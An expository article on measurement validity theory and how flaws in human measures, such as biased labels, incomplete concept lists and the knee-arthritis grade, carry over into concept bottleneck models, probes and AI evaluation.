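# How flawed human measures carry over into AI explanations and oversight

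## What a construct is and how a measure of it can fail

People who build, explain and supervise artificial intelligence (AI) systems describe them in existing terms, such as a radiologist's severity grade, a health risk score, a marking rubric, a list of types of harmful speech, or words like "honest" and "anxious". Most of these terms refer to things nobody can observe directly, so someone had to devise a way to measure them, usually in people and for purposes unrelated to AI. Psychologists and educational testers have argued for more than seventy years about when to trust such measures. Their field, validity theory, provides most of the concepts for asking how faults in human measures carry over into AI systems.

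A measure can be reliable, meaning that its scores are consistent across raters, repetitions or rewordings, and still measure the wrong thing. In 1934 Kelley and Krey published schoolchildren's ratings of one another's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, along with results from a word-association test of the same traits. Campbell and Fiske (1959) reexamined the figures in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. The ratings had good reliability, with coefficients from .74 to .89, where 1 would be perfect. Yet honesty ratings correlated .78 with drive ratings, nearly as high as the honesty ratings' own reliability of .80. Ratings and word-association scores for the same trait correlated only .10 to .16.

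Part of that last result is noise, because the word-association test had reliabilities of only .28 to .42. The standard correction for this divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. It raises the agreement to between about .18 and .28, which is still poor, and the correlation between honesty and drive to about .92. So the children were reporting something consistently, but they hardly distinguished an honest classmate from a hard-working one. Most likely they were reporting a general good opinion of the child. Campbell and Fiske saw "almost total invalidity" in these results.

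Honesty is a construct, an attribute that nobody observes directly and that people must infer from indicators, such as a returned wallet or a classmate's opinion. An instrument is the whole procedure that turns indicators into a score, which can be a number or a category. It includes the form, the instructions and the scoring rule. Construct validity is how far the evidence supports reading the score, for a stated use, as a measure of the construct named in the instrument's title. Validity requires reliability, because a score that changes at random cannot measure anything, but reliability alone is not enough.

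Human constructs enter the oversight of AI at several points. When a hospital trains a model on X-rays that radiologists have graded, the grades are the training labels, and the model learns to reproduce them however well or poorly they reflect the disease. Engineers explain a model's output through named concepts, most literally in a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts those concepts and then computes its output from the predictions. An AI judge, a language model that scores another model's output, usually works from a written rubric with headings such as "helpfulness". A safety classifier sorts text into categories that people defined, such as "toxic". A threshold on a risk score sets the level of predicted risk at which a clinician, a court or a piece of software acts.

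### What makes a score valid

Early testers mostly treated validity as a test's correlation with some outcome, called the criterion. This works when the outcome is what the tester cares about. For example, an employer who has applicants move blocks around only wants to know whether the score predicts good work. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addresses the harder case, in which no available criterion is fully valid.

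They imagine a test, X, that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. Using X to predict sweating requires no interpretation of what X measures. But if someone calls X a test of proneness to anxiety, someone else could argue that it measures academic ambition instead, so the investigator gathers more evidence. In the example, X also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, .55 with the loss of intellectual efficiency under painful electric shock and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class, vocational aim or values. The near-zero correlations matter as much as the high ones because they rule out the ambition interpretation.

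Cronbach and Meehl call the web of expected relations a nomological network. A construct gets its meaning from the laws, often only statistical ones, that tie it to other constructs and to observations. Calling a test a measure of the construct is justified to the extent that results match the network's predictions. When two tests don't correlate as predicted, either test or the theory may be at fault, and the correlation alone doesn't show which. Researchers also have to agree on the network. If one means only overt assault by "aggressiveness" and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will count against the test for the first.

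They thought it would rarely be possible to give a single coefficient of construct validity, but sometimes possible to set bounds on it. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common. If creativity by definition excludes knowledge, and a creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16 per cent of the creativity test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates .60 with a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity, 36 per cent is a tentative lower bound on the share that reflects creativity. Together, the two correlations leave a wide range for that share, from 36 to 84 per cent.

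Cronbach and Meehl give an example that bears on AI. A researcher wants to know whether patients who count the dots in a printed figure are "compulsively rigid", and uses a psychiatrist's ratings as the standard. One patient counted no dots but has a high rating. The psychiatrist explains that the man was rather easygoing, but did lean over to straighten a desk blotter. Cronbach and Meehl observe that the criterion in this case is "no more valid than the test". The same doubt applies to any accuracy figure for a model scored against human labels, because the labels may be no more valid than the model's outputs.

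Few researchers did the work this programme required. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack concludes that the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown, which does not mean that it is low.

Campbell and Fiske gave the programme a practical form, in which researchers measure several traits, each by several methods, and correlate all the measures. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait, and discriminant evidence is the lack of strong correlation between measures of different traits. Correlations between different methods of measuring the same trait should be well above zero, and higher than that trait's correlations with other traits measured in other ways. They should also be higher than the correlations among different traits measured by the same method, a requirement that most published measures failed.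 Finally, the traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method one uses. The classic example of a failure is "social intelligence". Three subtests of it correlated with one another at .23 to .31, and each correlated at least as strongly with its counterpart on an ordinary test of mental alertness (.31 to .48).

On this account, reliability and validity lie on one continuum, which runs from agreement between the most similar methods available (reliability) to agreement between the most different (validity). If two graders who learned from the same handbook give the same grades, their agreement falls near the reliability end.

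Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) sorts the ways a measure can fail into two major threats. Construct under-representation means that the measure leaves out part of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores vary with something other than the construct, as when a test of subject knowledge demands so much reading that poor readers score below what they know. Familiar passages and unintended clues can instead raise scores above what people know. Messick held that both threats operate in every assessment, so the question is how much they affect it. People can also disagree about what is irrelevant. Skill in communicating mathematics is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader "mathematical power" that American teaching standards named as a goal. Messick used "score" for any coding or summary of observed regularities,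 including clinical appraisals and ratings of products, so a harm label on a chat transcript also counts as a score.

He also distinguished six aspects of validity, which a driving test can illustrate:

- Content: whether the route includes the roundabouts and fast roads that drivers will meet.
- Substantive: whether candidates really look for hazards or just turn their heads because examiners watch for it.
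- Structural: whether the marking lets neat parking make up for running a red light.
- Generalisability: whether the result would hold on other roads, on other days and with other examiners.
- External: whether scores relate as expected to other evidence, such as later crashes.
- Consequential: who ends up without a licence, and whether a flaw in the test is the reason.

The consequential aspect has caused the most disagreement. In 1989 Messick crossed evidence and consequences with interpretation and use to make a fourfold table, with construct validity in every cell. But he held that bad social effects count against the validity of a test's use only when they come from under-representation of the construct or from irrelevant variance; otherwise they are a matter for social policy. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that "validity" covers two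 incompatible concerns, support for what a score means and support for what people do with it. Shepard (2016) would keep them together, arguing that a purpose always frames the design of a test, but calls the fourfold table a mistake because it separated things that belong together.

In 2013 Michael Kane proposed a method that requires less agreement about what "validity" means. The person who wants to use a score states the claim, lists the inferences that lead to it and tests the assumptions behind each. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) summarises the chain of inferences as running from a performance to a score, then to similar tasks, to the real domain and finally to a decision. If a classifier scores a comment as toxic and a website then deletes it, somebody has to defend the score, the expectation that similar comments would score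 alike, the step from the classifier's category to what readers find toxic, and the deletion. Kane insists that the decision needs its own support because evidence for an interpretation does not validate a use, though a bad use does not necessarily discredit the interpretation. *The argument-based approach to validity* (Hawkins, Sawatzky and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point to health researchers, who often ask for "a valid measure" although people may respond to the same measure differently in different contexts.

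Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, rejected most of this. They argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They conclude that research should study how the attribute produces the scores instead of collecting correlations with other attributes.

The dispute matters in practice. Suppose researchers validate a score as a measure of attribute A, but the score responds to B, which accompanies A in the population they studied. Their correlations will look right, but the score will fail in a population where A and B don't occur together. The original evidence would give no warning of this, though a study of what produces the score might. On the other hand, the causal definition is hard to apply to "helpfulness" or "harm", where people disagree about whether there is a single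 attribute at all. It is even harder to apply to the traits of a language model. Freiesleben (2026), who sides with Cronbach and Meehl in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, doubts that anyone knows what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, and notes that research on models' internals has mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or a particular city.

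Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat the causal and argument-based views as complementary, with the causal view describing what validity is and the argument-based view describing how to establish it. This approach is more useful for tracing a flaw from a human measure into a machine, because odd correlations show that something is wrong, and we find out where by asking what causes the scores.

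### Equal knowledge, unequal scores

Messick's knowledge test with too much reading in it harms some groups and spares others. The condition that rules this out is measurement invariance: the same score means the same level of the construct in every group or kind of subject. Write X for the score, T for the true level and G for the group. Invariance holds when

$$P(X = x \mid T = t, G = g) = P(X = x \mid T = t)$$

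for every score, level and group. Once the true level is known, learning a person's group should not change the score one expects. The formula does not require groups to have equal average scores, because groups may really differ in T.

A hypothetical history test has forty questions and a pass mark of 27, and pupils don't guess. Pupils in group A read fluently and get credit for everything they know. Pupils in group B take the test in a second language and have a one in five chance of misreading each question, which loses them the mark. A pupil in group A who knows 30 of the answers scores 30 and passes. A pupil in group B who knows 30 scores 24 on average and has about a 12 per cent chance of passing, because they can misread no more than three of those thirty questions. A pupil in group B would need to know 34 answers to score at least 27 on average.

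Retesting would not reveal the problem, because the second set of scores would also centre on 24. Adding six points to every score in group B would not correct it either, because a pupil who knows 20 answers loses four points on average, while a pupil who knows all 40 loses eight.

A standard check can miss this flaw. Testers look for differential item functioning, which Peh and colleagues define as candidates of equal ability but different groups having different chances of success on a question. Testers cannot observe ability directly, so the common Mantel–Haenszel procedure matches candidates on their total score instead. When reading difficulty lowers scores on every question equally, it lowers the total too. Pupils who score 24 have answered 60 per cent of the questions correctly whichever group they are in, so the check finds no difference, although those in group B typically know about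 six more answers. Detecting the flaw requires a measure of knowledge that does not depend on reading, such as an oral exam.

### From a loose concept to an instrument

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem of the kind social scientists have long faced. They adapt a scheme by the political scientists Adcock and Collier (2001), which moves from the background concept (everything people mean by a term) to the systematised concept (an explicit definition), then to the instruments and the measurements they produce.

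Their example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every sense of "demean". To systematise it, researchers choose specific groups, for example women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They specify which observable patterns count, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease, and define the score as the number of such patterns in an output. To build the instrument, they then choose annotators, write guidelines with examples and counterexamples, run pilots and set a procedure for adding up the annotators' marks. Finally, they apply the instrument to a sample of outputs.

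The scheme separates objections to a definition from faults in the instrument, which people tend to confuse. Someone with a disability may object that the list omits calling disabled people "inspirational". This is an objection to the definition, a case of under-representation, and more annotator training won't resolve it. Debating the definition, in turn, won't uncover a bug that drops one pattern from the sum, because that is a fault in the instrument.

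Wallach and colleagues list seven "lenses", set out earlier by Jacobs and Wallach (2021), for checking both the definition and the instrument. Content, convergent, discriminant, predictive and consequential validity come more or less directly from the testing tradition. Face validity is whether the definition and the instrument look reasonable, and hypothesis validity is whether the measurements confirm what people already know about the concept. A discriminant check on the demeaning-text measure would compare it with measures of hostile or merely negative text. Some overlap is expected, but near-identical scores would suggest that the instrument measures hostility in general.

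Wallach and colleagues object that machine learning researchers often jump from the background concept straight to an instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, give a high-level definition of a stereotype and leave crowdworkers to decide the rest, including whether a factually true generalisation counts. Wallach and colleagues also warn against giving models competency tests designed for humans without changing them. Researchers who have validated an instrument in one context need to validate it again before using it in another.

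### Inherited and added failures

When an AI system uses a human measure, validity flaws can come from two sources. An inherited failure is a flaw the human measure already had. An added failure is a flaw that arises when a model learns, predicts or applies the measure.

Suppose a company trains a model to predict scores on the history test from pupils' homework. A pupil in group B knows 30 answers, scores 24 on the test, and gets a prediction of 22. With T for the true level, H for the human measure and M for the model's output,

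$$M - T = (H - T) + (M - H)$$

which here is −8 = −6 + (−2). Six points of the error are inherited and two are added. Developers who compare predictions with test scores see only the two. A model that predicted 24 for this pupil would look perfect to them and be six points wrong, and more training data of the same kind would only bring it closer to 24.

Most real cases are harder to work out than this sum. Nobody can observe T, so the inherited part has to be estimated from indirect evidence of the kind that Cronbach and Meehl, and Campbell and Fiske, describe. If the measure leaves out part of the construct, there is no number to subtract for that part.

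Disagreement with the human measure is not always a failure, either. Had the model predicted 29, its developers would have recorded an error of five points instead of two, even though the prediction would have been within a point of the truth. Cronbach and Meehl give the thermometer as a precedent. People first took it seriously because it roughly agreed with what felt hot. They came to prefer it to touch because observers agreed on the reading, because melting points and gas pressures fell into regular patterns, and because a theory of heat eventually explained why. A model that merely departs from its labels does not yet have any evidence of this kind.

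Added failures are easiest to see when a language model answers a questionnaire written for people. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) reviews such studies. In one, by Oh and Demberg (2025), relabelling the options in a moral dilemma from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' apparent preferences. In another, models agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts. Personality items also appear word for word on the web, so a model may be completing a familiar text. None of this counts against the questionnaires as measures of people, because, as Lin notes, what a score could mean depends on the respondent.

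Whether a flaw is inherited or added can depend on how people used the measure before the model. If clinicians were already using a scale on patients it did not suit, a model that learns from their records inherits the misfit. The misfit is added if clinicians used the scale only on patients it suited and the model's deployment extends it to others, even when the wrong scores are the same in both cases.

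## How named concepts are built into a model, and what their scores can hide

In most AI systems, human measures enter only through the training labels. A concept bottleneck model also has them in the middle of its computation, where anyone can read them, so it is a good place to study inherited and added failures. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived an older idea and gave it the form that most later work uses. They tried it on grading knee arthritis from X-rays, with ten clinical signs as the concepts, and on identifying bird species in photographs, with 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

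### From photograph to concepts to species

In the bird model, the input x is a photograph. A first network, g, turns it into 112 numbers, one for each attribute. A second and much smaller network, f, receives only those numbers and picks one of 200 species. The output is

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

and whatever f uses about the photograph has to pass through the concept scores, ĉ = g(x). This is the bottleneck.

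Training requires photographs for which people have recorded both the concepts, c, and the species, y. Write L_C for the penalty for wrong concepts and L_Y for the penalty for a wrong species. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two networks:

- Independent: g minimises L_C(g(x), c), and f separately minimises L_Y(f(c), y), using the human concept labels as its input. Only when the model is in use does f receive g's predictions instead.
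- Sequential: g trains in the same way and then stays fixed, while f minimises L_Y(f(g(x)), y), using g's predictions.
- Joint: both networks together minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λL_C(g(x), c), where λ sets how much the concepts count.

Joint training is the only method in which a mistake about the species can change how the model scores wing colour. For the birds, Koh and colleagues set λ at only 0.01. Their joint model got the species wrong 19.9 per cent of the time, compared with 24.0 per cent for the independent model and 17.5 per cent for an ordinary network without concepts.

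The design's main attraction is that a person can edit a concept's score. If the model gives "black wings" a score of 0.1 but a birdwatcher can see that the wings are black, she can set the score to 1, and f recomputes the species. She can also test whether the model would still have predicted "cuckoo" with a different beak. Koh and colleagues point out that such an edit changes a value inside the model and shows nothing about cause and effect among real birds.

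Editing scores is also difficult in practice. In the sequential and joint bird models, f receives raw scores with no upper or lower limit, so no particular value means "certainly present". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent". Edits worked best in independent models, where f had trained on the same kind of values that a person supplies. In a joint knee model with λ at 0.01, replacing the predicted signs with the radiologists' readings made the predicted grades slightly less accurate, which suggests that the scores contained more than the signs they were named after.

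### Looking for concepts in a finished model

Most networks have no concept layer, so researchers use probes to describe these networks in human terms. For example, they take photographs that people have sorted into striped and unstriped, record the network's activations for each, and fit a small classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. Researchers also use probes to look for lying in language models.

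Concept activation vectors, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, build on a linear probe. The vector v is the direction in the space of activations that leads most directly from "unstriped" to "striped". If a stands for the activations and h(a) for the network's zebra score, then

$$\nabla h(a) \cdot v$$

is the rate at which the zebra score rises as the activations move in the striped direction. Analysts report how often this is positive across photographs of zebras.

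Probes need no retraining and work for any concept that someone can collect examples of. But the network may not have learned the concept in a form that a linear probe can find. Koh and colleagues' probes got about 9 per cent of the bird attributes wrong, against 3 per cent for the bottleneck models. An accurate probe also doesn't show that the network uses the concept. The slope gives some evidence of use, but v will also pick up anything else that the striped examples share, such as grass in the background. In a bottleneck model, f receives only the concept scores, so its predictions must be based on them, but the scores may not measure the concepts they are named after.

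### What concept accuracy cannot detect

The usual check is concept accuracy, the agreement between g(x) and the human labels on examples that the model did not train on. Koh and colleagues take high concept accuracy as evidence that the model's concepts match the "true concepts". But the labels are themselves a human measure and, as with the history test, a model can match them exactly and still be wrong. Write a label as

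$$c = t + b_G + e$$

where t is the true level, b_G is the bias that affects group G, and e is random noise that averages zero. A model that reproduces the label perfectly has no concept error, but its error against the truth is b_G + e, so it keeps all of the bias.

Suppose dermatologists grade skin redness from 0 to 10. Their grades are correct on average for patients with light skin but two points too low for patients with dark skin, because redness is harder to see on dark skin.

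Real models don't reproduce random noise. A model that minimises squared error does best by predicting the average label for photographs like the one in front of it:

$$g^*(x) = E[c \mid x] = E[t \mid x] + E[b_G \mid x]$$

The noise has averaged out, but the bias remains. Skin tone is visible in a photograph, so training pushes the model to subtract two points for dark skin. The table compares three possible models. It assumes equal numbers of patients with light and dark skin, the same spread of redness in both groups, photographs clear enough to reveal t, and noise with a standard deviation of one point.

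| Model's output | Typical error against the labels (root mean square) | Average error against the truth, light skin | Average error against the truth, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the labels: t + b_G | 1.00 | 0 | −2 |
| Cannot detect skin tone: t − 1 | 1.41 | −1 | −1 |
| Correct: t | 1.73 | 0 | 0 |

Developers who choose by concept accuracy will pick the first model, which is the worst of the three for patients with dark skin, and reject the correct one. Hiring more graders doesn't help. If nine graders score every patient and the developers average the results, the noise shrinks to a third of a point but the bias stays at two points. The first model's error against the labels falls from 1.00 to 0.33, so it looks three times better. Edits would not reveal the problem either if the "corrected" values come from the same graders.

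The bird labels show another way concept accuracy can mislead. Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, every crow was given that label. This removes stray mistakes but keeps any mistake that most annotators make. It also makes each label describe the species instead of the bird in the photograph. A network can then score well by recognising the species and giving its typical attributes.

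Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, found behaviour that fits this. They blacked out parts of the bird in each image and measured how much the concept scores changed. Covering the part a concept referred to changed its score by 0.113 on average, while covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In one example, they hid the tail and the model's prediction of the tail's colour did not change.

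### How a score comes to carry more than its name

The problem Raman and colleagues describe concerns the evidence used to compute a concept score. Leakage occurs when the score also contains information about the output that isn't part of the named concept, which f can then use.

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) explains leakage with a classifier whose concepts include "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so yes-or-no answers for these two concepts cannot separate them. But suppose g gives every cat 0.95 for fur and 0.90 for tail, and every dog 0.90 for fur and 0.95 for tail. Rounded to yes or no, every score is correct, so concept accuracy is perfect. The network f can still tell cats from dogs by checking which score is higher.

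Joint training rewards this code. The standard penalty for giving a score of p to a concept that is present is −ln p. Scores of 0.95 and 0.90 give a total penalty of 0.157, compared with 0.103 for two scores of 0.95, so the code adds 0.054 to the concept penalty. Guessing between cat and dog gives a penalty of ln 2, or 0.693, and the code can remove nearly all of that. The code can therefore lower the total penalty even when λ, the weight on the concept penalty, is 1. When λ is 0.01, as in the bird model, the code's added concept penalty shrinks to 0.00054.

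*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* traces the trouble to the loss itself. In that paper, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out that the loss requires each score to contain enough information to predict its concept, but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures the excess as

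$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

Here H is uncertainty about the output. In the first term we know only the yes-or-no concepts, and in the second we also know the scores. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the first term is one bit and the second is zero, so the two scores leak one bit.

The first demonstrations came in 2021. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues cut the knee X-ray model down to a single concept, once for each of the ten signs. For comparison, they predicted the arthritis grade, which runs from 0 to 3, from the radiologists' value for that sign. The typical error of these predictions was between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the sign. The joint models, which had to estimate the sign from the X-ray, had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50. An estimate of a sign should not predict the grade better than the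 sign itself, so the scores must have held other information about the knee. Independent and sequential models performed about as well as the comparison, and Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that joint training was the cause.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that concept scores can carry extra information even without joint training. They removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digit images and trained a network on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", so the right answer was always no. They then fixed that network and trained a second one to tell odd digits from even ones, using only the first network's two probabilities. The concept labels are useless for this task, so accuracy should have been 50 per cent, but it was 69 per cent. The first network was never trained to distinguish odd from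 even, but its probabilities helped because some digits look more like a four or a five than others do.

In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent quantities and trained a model to predict whether at least two of them were positive. They gave the model concepts for only two. Knowing only whether those two are positive allows at most 75 per cent accuracy. The jointly trained model was right more than 90 per cent of the time, and each of its two concept scores also predicted the missing third concept fairly well. The model's accuracy therefore did not reveal that one of the three necessary concepts was missing.

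Havasi and colleagues measured the damage on the bird photographs, using Koh and colleagues' full list of attributes. A joint model with λ at 0.01 named 82.1 per cent of species correctly, but got all 112 attributes right in only 0.1 per cent of photographs. The figures for an independent model were 72.8 and 48.1 per cent. Koh and colleagues had reported the average error per attribute for the same two designs, and the joint model's was slightly lower, at 3.1 per cent against 3.4. The leakier model can therefore score better on the usual average. When Havasi and colleagues replaced predicted attributes with the recorded ones, the joint models soon got worse at naming species. Such edits had not improved Koh and colleagues' joint bird model either. They did help when f received probabilities instead of raw scores, though that version got 22.4 per cent of species wrong instead of 19.9. The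 harm therefore probably depends in part on how one inserts the new value.

Almudévar and colleagues report the starkest figures. They trained models to name an object's shape in MPI3D, a set of images in which every factor is known. The concept list included every remaining factor except the object's horizontal and vertical position. A standard bottleneck model predicted every concept correctly and named the shape correctly 99.9 per cent of the time. Two models that reduced each concept to yes or no before using it named the shape correctly only 24.2 per cent of the time. The listed concepts evidently carry little information about shape, and most of the standard model's success came from information that was not on the list.

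A developer who saw only the 99.9 and the 100 per cent would conclude that the listed concepts explain the shape. Leaving out concepts that a task needs is called construct under-representation, and poor accuracy normally reveals it. Leakage removes that warning by adding irrelevant variance to the listed concepts. Suppose a knee model's "bone spur" score also reflects the width of the joint space. A radiologist notices that the supposed spur is a mark on the film and sets the score to zero. The predicted grade falls, but partly because the change also erased correct information about the joint space. The explanation "severe because of a bone spur" was also wrong, since part of the score came from the joint space.

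### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to give f only a yes or no for each concept. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tried this on artificial data whose concepts had no bearing on the output. Accuracy was high with graded scores, but with yes-or-no values it fell to about 50 per cent, as it should have. The drawback is lower accuracy, which *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) attributes to training the two networks separately, so that they cannot adapt to each other. In Havasi and colleagues' bird experiment, the yes-or-no model identified 79.5 per cent of species correctly, three points below the best joint model.

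Some of that gap arises because the model predicts each concept separately, so its predictions cannot reflect the fact that fur and scales exclude each other. Havasi and colleagues had the model predict the concepts in sequence, using the earlier predictions to inform each new one. This version named 81.7 per cent of species correctly and got every attribute right in 81.4 per cent of photographs. By their timings, it took about five times as long to train as the models with graded scores.

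A long list of yes-or-no values can carry a lot of information even if its entries mean nothing, so even these values are not completely safe. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through the space of digit images and treated the side on which an image fell as a concept. One such concept gave 56 per cent accuracy at telling odd digits from even ones, and a hundred gave 78 per cent. High accuracy from a hundred named concepts is therefore weak evidence that the names matter.

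*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests more directly whether a model relies on what its concepts mean, by shuffling the concept labels. A model that does should then do no better than chance. The yes-or-no model passed this test on two standard sets of photographs. A "label-free" model, which takes its concept labels from a vision-language model instead of people, remained almost as accurate as before.

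In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested a label-free model on simple computer-drawn scenes. Its concept labels came from CLIP, an older vision-language model. On average, only about a third of the concepts CLIP marked as present were actually there, and CLIP missed more than two thirds of the concepts that were present. Even so, the finished model detected the target object almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.96 out of 1. A high score can therefore hide a machine annotator's errors in labelling concepts, just as it can hide gaps in the concept list.

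Another remedy is to add unnamed concepts that can hold whatever the list lacks. Mahinpei and colleagues tried adding an unnamed graded score, but it did not come to represent the missing concept, and the named scores kept leaking. Havasi and colleagues had more success with unnamed yes-or-no concepts, using up to 100 of them for the bird task. When they shortened the list of attributes, this model matched the joint model's accuracy, and edits still worked. Koh and colleagues had worried that a side channel might duplicate a named concept and so weaken edits to it, and *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) still lists this as a drawback. Havasi and colleagues acknowledge a different drawback, which is that the unnamed concepts may make no sense to anyone.

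They also proposed a completeness score,

$$C = \frac{I(y; c)}{I(y; c, x)}$$

which is the share of the available information about the output that the named concepts contain. A low value warns that the list is too short. A high value is less reassuring, because y is a human label too. If the dermatologists who misjudge redness also decide how severe the disease is, a list containing their redness grades could score close to 1 with the bias intact.

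Almudévar and colleagues keep the graded scores but add a third term to the loss, known as an information bottleneck. For a yes-or-no concept, it penalises scores for differing from +3 when the label is "present" and from −3 when it is "absent". Photographs with the same label then get nearly the same score, so the score can carry little other information. On MPI3D, the strongest version removed all detectable information about the withheld factors, and accuracy at naming the shape fell from 99.9 to 24.9 per cent. The drop shows how poorly the listed concepts predict the shape on their own.

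The penalty achieved less on ordinary photographs. For CIFAR-10, a set of small images of animals and vehicles, the ordinary bottleneck model's scores removed 18.5 per cent of the uncertainty about withheld attributes. The strongest penalty lowered this only to 17.6 per cent, while accuracy fell from 73.8 to 70.5 per cent. The penalty also does not correct inherited failures and could entrench them. It pulls each score towards the human label, so if the label is biased and the photograph contains evidence of the true level, the penalty makes the model less likely to keep that evidence.

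*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against trying to eliminate leakage. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. The paper proposes keeping the extra information but separating it from the part of the score that a person edits. One bird model had 22 named attributes and 500 unnamed activations. Training penalised it for naming the wrong species when given the correct attributes. It identified the species correctly 73.3 per cent of the time, against 47.6 per cent for an independent model with the same 22 attributes, and it predicted those attributes about equally well. Edits improved its accuracy, and on average it shared 4.3 of its five strongest inputs for a species with the independent model.

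This answers the complaint about edits well. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanations are partial but argues that they are still useful, and that a model without leakage could explain no more. The 26-point gap between the two models roughly measures how much the 22 attributes leave out, but it is visible only because the experiment trained both. Because f is linear in that model, a user could add up how much the unnamed activations contributed to a given identification, but could not tell what those activations stand for.

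## What a concept list leaves out, shown by a knee arthritis grade

If a list of bird attributes is too short, a model without leakage will get many species wrong, and its developers will notice. They get no such warning when the output leaves out the same things as the concepts. This can easily happen in medicine, where experts often define a disease by the signs they look for. In one well-documented example, Koh and colleagues' knee model predicts the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, a rating of arthritis on X-rays, from signs that radiologists use to assign it. Other researchers trained a network on the same X-rays to predict how much each knee hurt, so we can estimate some of what the grade misses.

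### What the grade records

In the 1950s J. H. Kellgren studied rheumatism among coal miners in north-west England, then tested how consistently observers read X-rays of hands and found that they disagreed widely. To give observers a common standard, Kellgren and Lawrence (1957), in *Radiological Assessment of Osteo-Arthrosis*, proposed five grades, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), with reference X-rays for comparison. Kohn, Sassoon and Fernando (2016), who recount this history in *Classifications in Brief*, write that Kellgren and Lawrence intended the grades for field surveys and clinical trials. The World Health Organization adopted the grades in 1961, according to *Review of CNN-Based Approaches for Preprocessing, Segmentation and Classification of Knee Osteoarthritis*, and some insurers now ask for a patient's grade before approving a knee replacement.

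The grade describes changes in and around the bone. In the usual modern wording, grade 2 requires definite bone spurs and possible narrowing of the joint space, the gap on the X-ray where the cartilage lies. Grade 4 requires large spurs, marked narrowing, severe sclerosis (hardening of the bone beneath the cartilage) and deformed bone ends. Pain does not affect the grade. The scale also has no grade for a knee that has lost cartilage without growing spurs, and it does not cover the joint behind the kneecap.

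Kellgren and Lawrence tested the scale on 510 X-rays of eight joints, from 85 people aged 55 to 64. Two observers' grades correlated 0.83 for knees, but only 0.10 for wrists. Later users had more trouble applying the scale, partly because the 1957 paper never specified which signs belong to which grade. According to Kohn and colleagues, Schiphof and others found five different versions of the criteria in studies published between 1966 and 2006. When two trained readers applied all five to X-rays of 3,071 people, the original version agreed only moderately with the others (a weighted kappa of about 0.5, where 1 is perfect).

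Critics often add that the grade came from white British populations. This is plausible for Britain in the 1950s, but Kohn and colleagues give the sample's age and urban setting, not its ethnicity. Even if the critics are right, that is only a reason to check whether the grade works equally well for other people.

### Predicting the grade

Koh and colleagues took their X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study of people who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. They had 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit, from 4,172 patients. Their model's ten concepts cover three signs in different parts of the joint: bone spurs in four places, sclerosis in four and narrowing in two.

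The initiative's radiologists had also scored eight other features, covering cysts, calcium deposits in the cartilage and worn-down bone. Koh and colleagues dropped these because each was absent from at least 95 per cent of the training X-rays and including them made the predicted grades less accurate. The choice of concepts for the model therefore depended partly on the grade.

The grade also determined which patients had full concept labels. Except for narrowing, radiologists scored the signs only in patients who had a grade of 2 or more in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues followed an earlier analysis of the data and entered zeros for everyone else. The signs then could not distinguish most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, so the researchers merged the two grades, leaving a scale from 0 to 3.

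On this scale, the typical error (root mean square) was 0.418 for the joint model, 0.435 for the independent model and 0.441 for an ordinary network without concepts, so the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. A sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data did as well as the ordinary network trained on all of it.

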